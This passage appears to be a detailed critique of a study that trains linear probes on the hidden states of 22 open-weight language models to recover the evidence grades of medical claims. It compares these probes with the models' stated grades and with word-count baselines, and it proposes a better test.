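| EBM-NLP | 4,853 | 24 words | "Inhaled corticosteroid affects exacerbation rate in adults with asthma" | No |
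| Medical reversals | 395 | 130 words | A paragraph on locked pesticide boxes | Yes |
| CPSTF | 224 | 15 words | School-based asthma self-management "is an effective community health intervention for asthma" | Yes |
| USPSTF | 122 | 9 words | "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy" | Yes |

The claims from the two task forces follow set patterns. The USPSTF claims are short headings that never include the grade. For the CPSTF claims, the software added "is an effective community health intervention for" between the programme and the topic, even when the panel had found too little evidence or recommended against the programme.

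The reversals are much longer because they are whole summaries from the catalogue by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. Most of those printed in their paper describe a common practice, report the trial that tested it and end with a sentence beginning "This is a reversal of". One describes wearable activity trackers as popular for weight loss, then reports a trial in which people who used a tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, compared with 5.9 kg for those who recorded their activity on a website.

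*Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020) describes a database whose software finds new trial reports, extracts a snippet of each abstract that gives the main finding, and estimates the trial's risk of bias. The database held 673,191 reports by June 2020. Tayebi Arasteh used up to 20,000 of its entries. He used the snippet as the claim and converted the risk-of-bias estimate into a grade.

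The risk-of-bias estimate comes from a logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Marshall and colleagues trained it on abstracts of trials that Cochrane reviewers had assessed. Its inputs are the single words, word pairs and three-word sequences in a trial's title and abstract. It estimates the chance that reviewers would have rated the trial low risk in every category they assessed.

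Marshall and colleagues wanted this score to help rank search results. They did not predict separate categories of bias, such as inadequate random assignment, because abstracts often omit the necessary details and the predictions could mislead users. In the Trialstreamer part of the corpus, the claim and its grade therefore both come from the text of the same abstract.

*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman and Barzilay, 2019) presented Evidence Inference, one of the two ungraded sources, which pairs more than 10,000 questions with full trial reports. A question might ask whether a trial supports using aspirin instead of a placebo to reduce the risk of stroke. Tayebi Arasteh turned each significant result into a true claim, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron", and reversed it to make a false one, "Vitamin A significantly decreases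 serum iron".

This gave him 6,962 true claims and 6,962 false ones in the same style, which he could use to study truth separately from evidence strength. The other 5,746 claims from this source report no significant difference, and he marked their truth as uncertain.

The EBM-NLP claims have neither a grade nor a truth label and only add variety. *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018) introduced EBM-NLP, a collection of about 5,000 trial abstracts in which annotators marked the phrases that describe the patients, treatments and outcomes. To make the claims, Tayebi Arasteh's software inserted the longest marked phrase of each kind into the template "[treatment] affects [outcome] in [patients]".

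The software removed duplicates, texts of fewer than four words, fragments that were mostly numbers, and notices of corrections or retractions. It then split the remaining claims at random within groups, so that each part had a similar mix of grades. Of the graded claims, 14,425 went into a training set, 3,093 into a validation set for choosing among versions of the probe, and 3,093 into a test set.

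| Grade | From Trialstreamer | From the other three graded sources | Total | In the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 513 | 513 | 77 |
| Moderate | 4,970 | 103 | 5,073 | 761 |
| Low | 9,945 | 57 | 10,002 | 1,501 |
| Very low | 4,955 | 68 | 5,023 | 754 |
| All grades | 19,870 | 741 | 20,611 | 3,093 |

Trialstreamer supplied about 98% or 99% of the claims at each of the three lower grades and none of the high-grade claims. Tayebi Arasteh points out that grade and source are therefore closely linked, and he ran further tests to check how much a probe could be detecting the source rather than the grade.

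### The models

All 22 models are open-weight, meaning anyone who accepts the developer's terms can download and run them. The experiment required open-weight models because companies that offer a model only through an app or an online interface don't normally let users read its hidden states. The results therefore don't cover the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The models have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Twelve are general-purpose, including six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Six have extra medical training, such as Meditron-7B and the two Med42 models. The other four learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Three of these are Qwen or Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and the fourth is the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B.

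None of the models received any training on the claims. Tayebi Arasteh kept their parameters fixed and trained only the probes.

### Reading a grade from the hidden state

For example, Llama-3.1-8B processes the claim about polished and glazed surfaces, which has the grade "very low", and the software saves the last token's hidden state at every layer. Each hidden state consists of several thousand numbers.

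The probe calculates a weighted sum of these numbers for each of the four grades, then converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The grade with the largest sum gets the largest probability. During training, a penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of individual claims.

Tayebi Arasteh trained a separate probe for every layer and used the validation set to choose the best layer in each model, which was layer 28 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. He then scored the chosen probe on the test set, so the choice of layer did not inflate the scores. Performance rose over roughly the first third of a model's layers and then stayed about level, so the exact choice among later layers mattered little.

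Suppose the probe gives these probabilities for the surfaces claim:

| Grade | Rank | Probability | Rank × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Low | 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| High | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The most probable grade is "very low", so the probe is right about this claim. To put claims in order, Tayebi Arasteh used an expected grade:

s(h) = r₁p₁(h) + r₂p₂(h) + r₃p₃(h) + r₄p₄(h)

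Here h is the hidden state, r₁ to r₄ are the ranks of the four grades, and p₁(h) to p₄(h) are the probabilities the probe assigns to those grades. With "very low" as rank 1, the last column of the table sums to an expected grade of 1.77.

The expected grade keeps information that the most probable grade discards. If another claim had probabilities of 0.45, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.20, the probe would also label it "very low", but its expected grade would be 2.20. The probe therefore ranks the second claim as better supported, even though both get the same label.

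Across the 22 models, the median AUROC was 71.8%, with a range of 69.5% to 75.7%. Each model's AUROC is an average over the four grades, each tested against the other three. The grades count equally, so the 77 high-grade claims affect the result as much as the 1,501 low-grade ones.

The correlation between the expected grade and the correct grade was statistically significant in every model, with a median of 0.372. Claims with higher correct grades tended to get higher expected grades, but the expected grades overlapped a great deal across correct grades.

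The probe chose the correct grade for a median of 47.0% of claims, slightly below the 48.5% that answering "low" every time would have scored. Tayebi Arasteh compares the probe's score with the 25% expected from picking one of four grades at random. The AUROC is better evidence that the hidden states carry some information about the grade, because giving every claim the same answer would score only 50% on it.

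He also shuffled the grades among the claims and retrained the probes, to check whether the procedure would produce good scores even with meaningless grades. A probe with thousands of weights can fit such grades closely in training, but it should do no better than guessing on new claims unless something in the procedure gives away the answers. With shuffled grades, the median AUROC fell to 44.8%.

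On average, the real probes scored 27.3 points higher than the shuffled ones (95% confidence interval 26.4 to 28.3). This gap slightly overstates how well the real probes did, because the shuffled probes did worse than guessing. The median real probe scored 21.8 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Asking the model for a grade

To get each model's stated grade, Tayebi Arasteh gave it the text of the claim and asked it to rate the strength of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The model produced its most likely next token at each step, so its answer did not depend on chance.

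He used two prompts. One contained only the instruction and the four options. The other also included eight claims from the training set with their correct grades, two for each grade. The probe had learned from all 14,425 claims in that set.

A program then searched each response for one of the four grades. It looked for "very low" before "low" so that it would not record "very low" as "low". A response with no recognisable grade counted as an error. If Llama-3.1-8B answered "moderate" for the surfaces claim, its answer would be wrong, although the probe in the invented example was right.

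Tayebi Arasteh kept a model's results only if it gave a recognisable grade for at least half of the test claims and used no single grade in more than 80% of those answers. Without examples, six of the 22 models failed because they either kept repeating one grade or didn't follow the answer format. These were the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the Llama-8B and Qwen-32B versions of DeepSeek-R1. He argues that leaving them out makes the measured gap conservative. This assumes that they wouldn't have scored better than the models he kept.

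| | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models with usable answers | 16 | 15 |
| Median accuracy | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Range of accuracy | 11.7% to 38.8% | 9.1% to 33.8% |
| Median rank correlation with the correct grade | −0.034 | 0.075 |
| Average gap in accuracy behind the probe | 25.4 points | 27.4 points |

The 95% confidence intervals for the average gaps run from 22.0 to 28.5 points without examples and from 24.1 to 30.9 with them. In all 31 comparisons, the probe trained on a model's hidden states did better than the model's stated grades. In the median comparison, only the probe was right on 1,126 claims, and only the stated grade was right on 354. On the other claims, roughly half the test set, both were right or both were wrong.

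The rank correlations are more informative than the accuracy figures, because a model that grades every claim too generously can still rank them correctly. These models' correlations were close to zero, so shifting all their grades up or down wouldn't make them useful. The probe's median correlation in the same comparison was 0.342.

It's harder to tell whether the examples helped. Some models passed the check with only one of the prompts, so the two columns cover different sets of models, and comparing their medians doesn't show how the examples affected any particular model. The paper compares rank correlations for 20 models, which implies that only 11 passed with both prompts.

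### Results by grade

The accuracy gap varies widely between grades. This table shows the probe's accuracy minus the stated grade's accuracy in the median model, so a negative number means the stated grade was more accurate.

| Correct grade | Test claims | Probe's lead, no examples | Probe's lead, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77 | 50.6 points | −19.7 points |
| Moderate | 761 | −14.0 points | 25.0 points |
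| Low | 1,501 | 40.5 points | 32.6 points |
| Very low | 754 | 39.6 points | 33.4 points |

With either prompt, the probe identified both lower grades much better than the model's own statements did. Tayebi Arasteh considers this gap the most serious part of the failure, because readers most need a warning when a claim has weak support.

For the two higher grades, whether the lead was positive or negative depended on the prompt. He attributes this to the models' tendency to default to certain grades. The pattern suggests that, without examples, many models favoured "moderate" and so graded most moderate claims correctly and most others incorrectly. With examples, many seem to have favoured "high". The figures for the "high" grade are also less precise because they come from only 77 claims.

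Favouring the higher grades would also explain how some models scored well below 25%. A model would score 2.5% if it always answered "high" and 24.6% if it always answered "moderate", since those are the shares of test claims with each grade. The lowest score without examples, 11.7%, falls between these two, so the model could have got it by giving the evidence much higher grades than the labels, without avoiding correct answers.

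### Model size and training

Tayebi Arasteh did not find clearer internal distinctions between strong and weak evidence in larger models or in medical models. The table shows 14 of the 22 models, including all six whose stated grades he left out.

| Model | Parameters | Probe's AUROC | Probe's accuracy | Stated accuracy, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 75.7% | 53.7% | Left out |
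| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 75.1% | 51.3% | Left out |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 73.4% | 48.5% | Left out |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 71.8% | 46.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 70.4% | 47.0% | Left out |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 72.5% | 46.9% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 71.3% | 47.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 72.7% | 49.1% | 17.3% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 7 billion | 71.9% | 47.6% | 38.8% |
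| Med42-8B (medical) | 8 billion | 70.9% | 46.3% | 24.7% |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 70 billion | 72.8% | 46.8% | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 7 billion | 69.9% | 45.8% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 8 billion | 69.8% | 45.9% | Left out |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 32 billion | 69.5% | 44.8% | Left out |

The six Qwen3 models provide the cleanest test of the effect of size because they share a tokenizer and a training recipe. Their AUROC fell by about 2.7 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, compared with about 1.5 points across all 22 models. Both trends were statistically significant, but they had exceptions. Qwen3-32B did better than the 14-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, and both 70-billion-parameter models were above the overall median.

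Tayebi Arasteh stored the parameters of the six largest models at lower precision so that they would fit in memory. This can't explain the fall from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, because he ran all five Qwen3 models in that range at the same precision.

Probes on the reasoning models scored 2.2 points lower, on average, than probes on the other 18 models (interval 1.2 to 3.1). That comparison includes small Qwen3 models, which had unusually high scores and no reasoning counterparts of the same size. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the difference in the published scores is about 1.7 points, and the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs account for it. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 71.5%, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B.

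Medical models scored 1.2 points lower than general-purpose ones, but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for the number of tests. Some closely related models scored almost the same, such as Med42-70B (72.8%) and Llama-3.3-70B (72.7%).

Medical training didn't reliably improve the stated grades either. When prompted without examples, the most accurate model, Meditron-7B, and the least accurate, Med42-70B, were both medical models. Size had no consistent effect on the accuracy of these answers. Qwen3-32B was twice as accurate as Qwen3-8B, but both 70-billion-parameter models did worse than the 8-billion-parameter models in their families.

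Probes trained on different models also ranked the claims somewhat similarly. The median correlation between the expected grades from two models was 0.393, and the correlations were significant for all 231 pairs. Tayebi Arasteh takes this as a sign that very different models share an ordering of the claims. Some agreement would be expected anyway, because all the probes learned from the same grades.

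### How Tayebi Arasteh interprets the gap

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry an ordered signal of evidence strength that they don't state when asked. He therefore sees poor calibration as "partly a problem of expression", as well as one of missing knowledge. A model with no information about a claim's strength would need better training or access to the studies. If that information is already in its hidden states, developers could try to get the model to report it, or have a separate program read it.

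This interpretation affects which remedies could work. Some methods estimate a model's confidence from its output, for example by asking for a probability or checking whether repeated answers agree. He argues that these methods can't recover information that the output doesn't contain. He proposes an external check that reads the claim's text or the model's hidden states and flags weak claims for a clinician.

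His controls indicate that the probe mostly detects vocabulary and that it fails on grading systems it wasn't trained on. He therefore calls the signal a trace of a claim's wording, without claiming that the models understand evidence, and warns against assuming that a model represents every property a probe can detect.

He argues that the gap still matters, because it exists whenever a grade can be recovered from the hidden states and the model doesn't state it. A clinician who asks one of these models for a grade gets an answer unrelated to the label, although a classifier that takes little compute could have given a better one. Whether the classifier works by detecting vocabulary makes no difference to the clinician.

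He suggests that the importance of vocabulary may also explain why the smallest model had the best probe. Its hidden states may stay close to the words it has just read, which a linear probe can pick up easily. Larger models and reasoning models may reorganise the same information into forms that a weighted sum captures less well. If so, a lower score means the information is harder for this kind of probe to extract, but the larger model might still be able to use it. He didn't test this explanation.

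Tayebi Arasteh also says that testing two prompts can't show that the models are unable to state the grade. Prompts designed for the task, or a small amount of training in reporting grades, might narrow the gap. He adds that a different kind of probe could pick up the signal differently and so change the size of the gap.

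## What does the measured gap between stated and internal grades prove?

Tayebi Arasteh measured about 47% accuracy for the probes and 22% for the models' stated grades. This gap shows that a classifier trained on the labels in his corpus matched them better than the stated grades did. It doesn't show that the models had judged the evidence and failed to report the result. His controls suggest that the probes mostly detected vocabulary, and his counts imply that answering "low" for every claim would have been more accurate than the typical probe.

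### Word counts do better than hidden states

A hidden state carries information about the words in a claim, so a probe could predict the grade from vocabulary alone. To test for this, Tayebi Arasteh trained a second classifier on the text of the same claims, without using a language model.

That classifier used TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which turns a text into a list of weighted word counts. In its simplest form, a word's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 claims, a word that appears in 100 gets a weight of ln(10), or 2.3, while a word that appears in 990 gets only 0.01. His version also counted short sequences of words and characters. A logistic regression then learned to predict the grade from the weighted counts.

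The table compares the AUROCs. The combined and surface-feature figures come from subtracting the average differences he reports.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.9% |
| Hidden states, best model (Qwen3-0.6B) | 75.7% |
| Hidden states and the word-count score together | about 73% |
| Hidden states, median model | 71.8% |
| Claim length, hedging words and word frequency | about 61% |
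| Hidden states, within one source | 59.9% |
| Hidden states, topics left out of training | 58.0% |
| Hidden states, grading system left out of training | 52.0% |

Word counts did better than the probe in all 22 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both the majority baseline and a classifier that sees only the text. The paper subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's best score. For Tayebi Arasteh's median model, the difference in AUROC is 71.8 − 78.9, or −7.1 points.

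Tayebi Arasteh's shuffled-grade test can't show whether his probes detect the strength of evidence or only vocabulary. It resembles the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which use random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is how much better it does on the real task than on the random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Tayebi Arasteh's probes passed his test by 27.3 points, but shuffling the grades breaks their link with vocabulary as well as any link with evidence, so a probe that detects only words would also pass.

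*Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether models saw benchmark questions during training, requires two controls for this reason. One uses random labels, and the other is the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences in the text.

Probes can beat word counts on other properties. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes were 90% accurate, compared with 73% for TF-IDF (weighted word counts), at identifying which of six levels of thinking a question called for. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that its probe did much better than word statistics, and that combining a probe with another detection method often beat either one alone. The margin can be small, though. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studied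 models that tell users what they want to hear, TF-IDF trailed the probes by 1 to 8 points of AUROC.

Word counts did best here partly because of how the labels were made. The grades for 96% of the claims rely on a risk-of-bias score that another word-count classifier produced from the same abstracts. The TF-IDF classifier was therefore partly reproducing that classifier's output from some of the same text, an advantage it wouldn't have had if people had graded the evidence.

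The word-count baseline also had 14,425 labelled claims to learn from. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the word-count AUROC for detecting toxic text rose from 83.6% with 500 labels to 90.4% with about 5,000. The baseline is therefore hard for the hidden-state probes to beat. But most of what the probes learned to predict was a word-count score, which makes their success less impressive.

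### Do hidden states add anything to the words?

To test whether hidden states contain information that word counts miss, Tayebi Arasteh gave another classifier both the hidden state and the word-count classifier's score. Its AUROC was 5.6 points lower than that of word counts alone (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.2), and it did not beat word counts for any of the 22 models.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The combined classifier could have scored 78.9% by giving the hidden state no weight, so the drop suggests it fitted noise in the hidden state's thousands of extra values. That noise could have masked a small useful signal.

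A partial correlation is more informative because it measures how well the probe's ranking follows the correct grades after removing what the word-count score already explains. The result was 0.114, compared with a median of 0.372 before the adjustment. The paper reports that this remainder was significant in none of the 22 models, which is puzzling because, with 3,093 test claims, any correlation above about 0.035 would normally be significant. There may therefore be a weak signal beyond word counts, but it could still come from wording, such as word order, that TF-IDF mostly misses.

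He also compared pairs of claims with different grades and tested whether the probe and the word-count classifier each put them in the right order. The probe did worse than the classifier by 8.4 points for the least similar pairs, 8.9 for those in the middle and 8.4 for the most similar.

The best test of whether a probe detects a grade beyond vocabulary would have used pairs of claims with almost the same words but different grades. A word-count classifier has to guess on such pairs, so a probe that ordered them correctly would be detecting something other than vocabulary. The corpus contained almost no such pairs, so this test could not be run. Their absence is a fact about the corpus rather than the models, although Tayebi Arasteh calls it part of the finding.

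The probes detected more than a few obvious features. They scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier that used only a claim's length, its hedging words (such as "may") and how common its words were.

### New sources, topics and grading systems

Each source in the corpus has its own style, so a probe can predict some grades by recognising the source. For example, it could identify most of the high-grade claims by the phrase "This is a reversal of". When Tayebi Arasteh trained and tested probes within a single source, the median AUROC fell from 71.8% to 59.9%, which is still above chance. Recognising the source therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance.

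It could explain much of the fall, though. The overall AUROC averages one figure for each of the four grades, and no high-grade claim comes from Trialstreamer. Suppose a probe separated the high-grade claims perfectly because of their distinctive style. For an overall 71.8%, the other three grades would then need to average only (4 × 71.8 − 100) / 3 = 62.4%, close to the result within one source. This is a rough calculation from the published median, not a published result.

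He then trained probes on two grading systems and tested them on the third. If the probes had learned a general measure of evidence strength, they should have ranked claims from the new system better than chance. The median AUROC was 52.0% (range 49.8% to 54.5%), compared with 53.1% when the grades were shuffled.

A probe that detects vocabulary would fail in this way, but a competent judge of evidence might too. If the same label means different things in two grading systems, learning it in one does not help much in the other. For example, the harmonised grade "very low" covers both herpes screening, where the USPSTF was moderately certain, and trials in the bottom quarter of Trialstreamer's scores.

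The training sets were also very unequal. Without Trialstreamer, the two task forces supply at most 346 claims. Without one of the task forces, almost all the training claims come from Trialstreamer, which has no claims graded high. The test is therefore good reason to reject these probes as general measures of evidence strength, but it can't show that the models contain no such measure.

The median across models for new clinical topics was 58.0%, but individual topics ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the very high scores to the claims on those topics coming from a single source with its own pattern of grades. He also tried to remove the parts of the hidden states that identified the source, but the result wasn't stable.

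### Is the grade separate from truth?

Earlier probes could detect whether a statement was true, so a probe for evidence strength might just be detecting truth. Truth and evidence strength are hard to tell apart in the full corpus. Tayebi Arasteh found that a score meant to track grade also separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 84.2%.

He compared the two properties as directions. A direction is a list of weights, which you can picture as an arrow through the space of possible hidden states. A claim's score is how far its hidden state lies along the arrow. The cosine of the angle between the grade and truth arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

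To separate evidence strength from truth, he built a set with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims at the low grade, and 117 of each at the high grade. He left out the other two grades because they had too few claims with a known truth value. On this set, the grade direction predicted truth no better than chance (50.4%), and the angle between the grade and truth directions was 90.0°. He concludes that evidence strength is a distinct internal signal.

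But in the balanced set, almost all the low-grade claims and none of the 234 high-grade claims come from Evidence Inference, the collection of trial results that he turned into matched true and false claims. The graded corpus has only seven low-grade claims with a known truth value, all of them true, so at least 3,993 of the 4,000 low-grade claims must come from Evidence Inference. That collection has no evidence grades either, so he assigned "low" to every significant result as a rule of thumb.

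The change of source explains why probes scored 99.9% at distinguishing the two grades on this set but only 71.8% on the full corpus. For the 99.9% result, they only had to separate short trial results, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo", from task-force headings and long paragraphs about reversals. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that source explains the grade differences among true claims and among false claims, and he excludes those comparisons. But he still takes the 99.9% as support for a genuine separation between grade and truth.

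The lack of a link with truth is also unsurprising, given how he built the claims. Almost every true low-grade claim has a possible false version that differs only in direction, such as "decreases" instead of "increases", so recognising the Evidence Inference style doesn't help tell true claims from false ones.

The right angle adds little evidence, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, which have 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, which is an angle of about 89°. The full corpus produced an angle of 89.3° even though its grade direction predicted truth well.

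The probes for truth were also weak. Their median AUROC within the low grade was 58.5%, on only 34 claims. If half of those claims were true, the 95% interval for one model would extend about 20 points either way. Evidence strength and truth are different properties, but this test doesn't establish that the models represent them separately.

### Pushing along the grade direction

A probe can find information that a model never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which a probe could predict a property that the model's original task didn't depend on. Researchers can look for such a dependence by changing the hidden state and watching the output, a method known as steering.

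Tayebi Arasteh added the grade direction to the last token's hidden state as the model generated text:

h′ = h + α m w

Here h is the original hidden state, m is the average length of hidden states at that layer, w is the grade direction with length 1, and α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as an average hidden state. He varied α from −1 to 1 and measured how certain the model sounded by the probabilities of words that express certainty.

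Any large push can disturb a model's output, so he repeated the procedure with three random directions. Pushing along the grade direction raised stated certainty more steeply than a random push in only three of six models. The average difference in slope was −0.456, which was not significant (p = 0.393). He calculated the slopes only over the range in which the output stayed coherent.

This result rules out a strong, consistent effect of that direction on how certain these models sound. If the direction mostly reflects vocabulary, we have no reason to expect such an effect. But the test covered only six models, at one layer each, and it used a direction from a separate regression, not the weights of the probe that produced the 47% accuracy. Tayebi Arasteh draws no causal conclusion from the test.

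### Answering "low" every time

For his main result, Tayebi Arasteh compares the accuracy of the probes with that of the stated grades, and judges both against the 25% expected from random choice. He doesn't report a higher baseline that follows from his own counts. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 are graded low, so answering "low" every time would score 48.5%.

Only the probes for Qwen3-0.6B (53.7%), Qwen3-1.7B (51.3%) and Llama-3.3-70B (49.1%) did better than the constant answer, and Llama's confidence interval includes 48.5%.

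The constant answer would also beat the median score for stated grades without examples by 26.3 points (48.5 − 22.2), slightly more than the average gap of 25.4 points between the probes and the stated grades. A program could therefore reproduce the whole gap without reading any claims. Tayebi Arasteh excluded models that mostly repeated one grade, so he would have left out a model that always gave this answer.

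The probes had learned from their training data how common each grade was. If a claim's wording gave no clue to its grade, "low" was the best guess because it was right about half the time. Neither prompt gave the models these frequencies. One had no examples, and the eight examples in the other could have misled the models because they included two claims at each grade, although only 2.5% of the test claims are graded high.

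A fairer comparison would give the stated grades the same help. Researchers could use the training set to find which label most often accompanies each answer a model gives, then replace its test answers with those labels. If the answers contained no information about the labels, this would turn them all into "low", the most common label, and raise their accuracy to about 48.5%. The gap in accuracy would disappear even though the model had become no better at judging evidence.

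Rank correlation is a better measure here, and the difference between the probes' median of 0.342 and the stated grades' medians near zero is harder to dismiss. Identifying the distinctive high-grade claims can't explain the whole difference, because picking out all 77 and ordering the rest at random would give a correlation of only about 0.08. The probes still had an advantage, since they were trained on thousands of claims labelled with this corpus's grades.

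The baseline also matters for the warning flag that Tayebi Arasteh proposes for weakly supported claims. His probes identified claims graded low or very low with a median accuracy of 70.6%. Those grades make up 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims, so flagging every claim would be more accurate, at 72.9%. The flag ranks claims better than chance, with an AUROC of 69.2%, but a clinician would need to know how many weakly supported claims it catches at a manageable number of alerts.

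### Could an expert have given the right grades?

Suppose a trained GRADE rater saw only the sentence "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". Its label is "very low" because the trial was in the bottom quarter of Trialstreamer's scores. The rater could reasonably refuse to grade it, because the sentence omits how researchers assigned the samples, how many they tested and whether the people measuring roughness knew which samples were polished.

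Tayebi Arasteh didn't ask experts to grade the claims, so nobody knows whether 22% is worse than a person would do. The prompt also told models to choose one of the four grades, so they couldn't properly answer "there isn't enough information".

Even the full abstract often isn't enough to determine the grade. Marshall and colleagues compared their risk-of-bias score with Cochrane reviewers' ratings and found an AUROC of 80%. When they used the score to sort trials into two groups, it identified 46% of the trials that reviewers had rated low risk, and only 44% of the trials it classified as low risk had that rating. A model could therefore agree with Cochrane's reviewers and still disagree with a label based on this score.

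A model might also have graded all the evidence it knew for a claim, rather than just the trial that the label is based on. If a snippet reported that a statin lowered cholesterol in one small trial, a model could sensibly answer "high" because many other trials have found the same effect. That answer would always count as wrong in this test, since the mapping gives no Trialstreamer claim a grade above "moderate".

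The high-grade labels, 77% of which belong to reversals, have a different problem. Some of the summaries by Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe the evidence before the reversal as weak or disputed. For example, the summaries say that the World Health Organization had found too little evidence to make a recommendation on vitamin A for newborns, that the benefit of mammograms for women under 50 had not been established, and that earlier trials of hip protectors had mixed results.

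The text of the pesticide-box claim reports the trial that overturned the practice. Under such labels, a model that read it carefully and answered "low" because the evidence doesn't support the boxes would be marked wrong. A probe could get the claim right just by detecting the standard sentence at the end of these summaries. That may explain much of the probes' 50.6-point lead on high-grade claims when the models saw no examples.

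Label errors therefore affect the probe and the stated grades unequally. If the mapping wrongly labels a group of claims "low", the probe learns to repeat that mistake from its training labels, while a model that correctly applies the original grading system is marked wrong on those claims. Mislabelling can therefore widen the gap between probes and stated grades even if it makes the task harder for both.

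### How much of the result survives

Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges many of these limits and warns that probe results without lexical controls overstate what a model encodes. He also notes that few of his claims separate grade from truth and that he ran no test with clinicians.

His main defence, that the gap matters even if the probes detect only vocabulary, isn't convincing because the recovered grade is a poor measure of evidence strength for most of these claims. For those claims, "very low" means that the trial's abstract resembles those of trials with a higher risk of bias. This isn't a GRADE rating, though it could help someone decide which papers to check first.

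The defence also doesn't require hidden states. Tayebi Arasteh's text classifier, which uses only the claim, recovers the signal missing from a model's output more accurately than hidden states do, although he writes that "only the representation can" recover it. His proposed external check could use either the text or the hidden states, and the text is available even when a company doesn't release its model.

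The best-supported finding is that the stated grades failed. Their order had almost no relation to the labels, and their pattern changed with the prompt. Whatever the explanation, these models are not reliable for grading evidence from a bare claim. It's less clear that they were overconfident, because many of the labels don't measure how strong the evidence was.

The hidden states also contain some information related to the labels that length, hedging and source don't account for. It is still unclear whether any of it concerns evidence. *Excess Separability* notes that a linear probe's failure to find a property does little to show that the property is absent, because the model may store it in another form or at another token.

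### A test that could settle it

A better test would start with grades that people had assigned to full bodies of evidence, such as those in Cochrane's summary of findings tables. Models would read the evidence, and its wording alone would not reveal the grade. Tayebi Arasteh proposes part of this by calling for paraphrases and closely matched claims.

Drug X shows how researchers could build such a pair:

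- **Version A:** The doctors who counted strokes knew who was taking drug X. The doctors who counted bleeds did not.
- **Version B:** The doctors who counted bleeds knew who was taking drug X. The doctors who counted strokes did not.

The two versions contain the same words. If everything else is equal and knowing the treatment could have affected the counts, the evidence on strokes is weaker in version A and the evidence on bleeding is weaker in version B. Half the questions would concern strokes and half bleeding, so neither version would have lower grades overall, and a classifier that adds up word counts would be right about half the time. To do better, a reader has to connect the flaw with the outcome in the question.

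A linear probe would face the same difficulty if the hidden state only listed the words. If the probe succeeded, the model must already have combined the flaw with the outcome. Researchers would need to train the probe on many kinds of flaw, such as wide confidence intervals and unsuitable patients, and test it on kinds it hadn't seen, because otherwise it might learn just one sentence pattern.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used a similar idea to study whether hidden states reveal which capabilities a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states were 79% accurate, while two text-only methods scored about 62%. Hidden states can therefore contain this information even when the wording is misleading, and the same approach could test evidence grades.

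The comparison would also need stronger baselines. Besides word counts, researchers could use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, and a copy of the model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe identified parts of speech about as well from a random representation as from one trained language model, so a good probe score doesn't always depend on what a model has learned.

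The model would get the definition of each grade, the outcome in question and the threshold for an important effect. Researchers would then adjust its stated grades with the same labels used to train the probe, and score the adjusted grades and the probe's grades by rank correlation and by accuracy on each grade. Two trained raters would grade the same texts independently. Using reviews published after the model's training ended would reduce the chance that it had memorised the answers.

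The results would have different meanings depending on who or what succeeded.

| Trained raters | Word counts | Probe | Stated grade | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Any result | Any result | Any result | The texts or grades are unsuitable for the test |
| Succeed | Succeed | Succeeds | Fails | Wording still gives away the grade |
| Succeed | Fail | Fails | Fails | No sign that the model has judged the evidence |
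| Succeed | Fail | Succeeds | Fails | The model has combined the relevant facts but doesn't state the grade |
| Succeed | Fail | Succeeds | Succeeds | The model can judge the evidence and report the grade |

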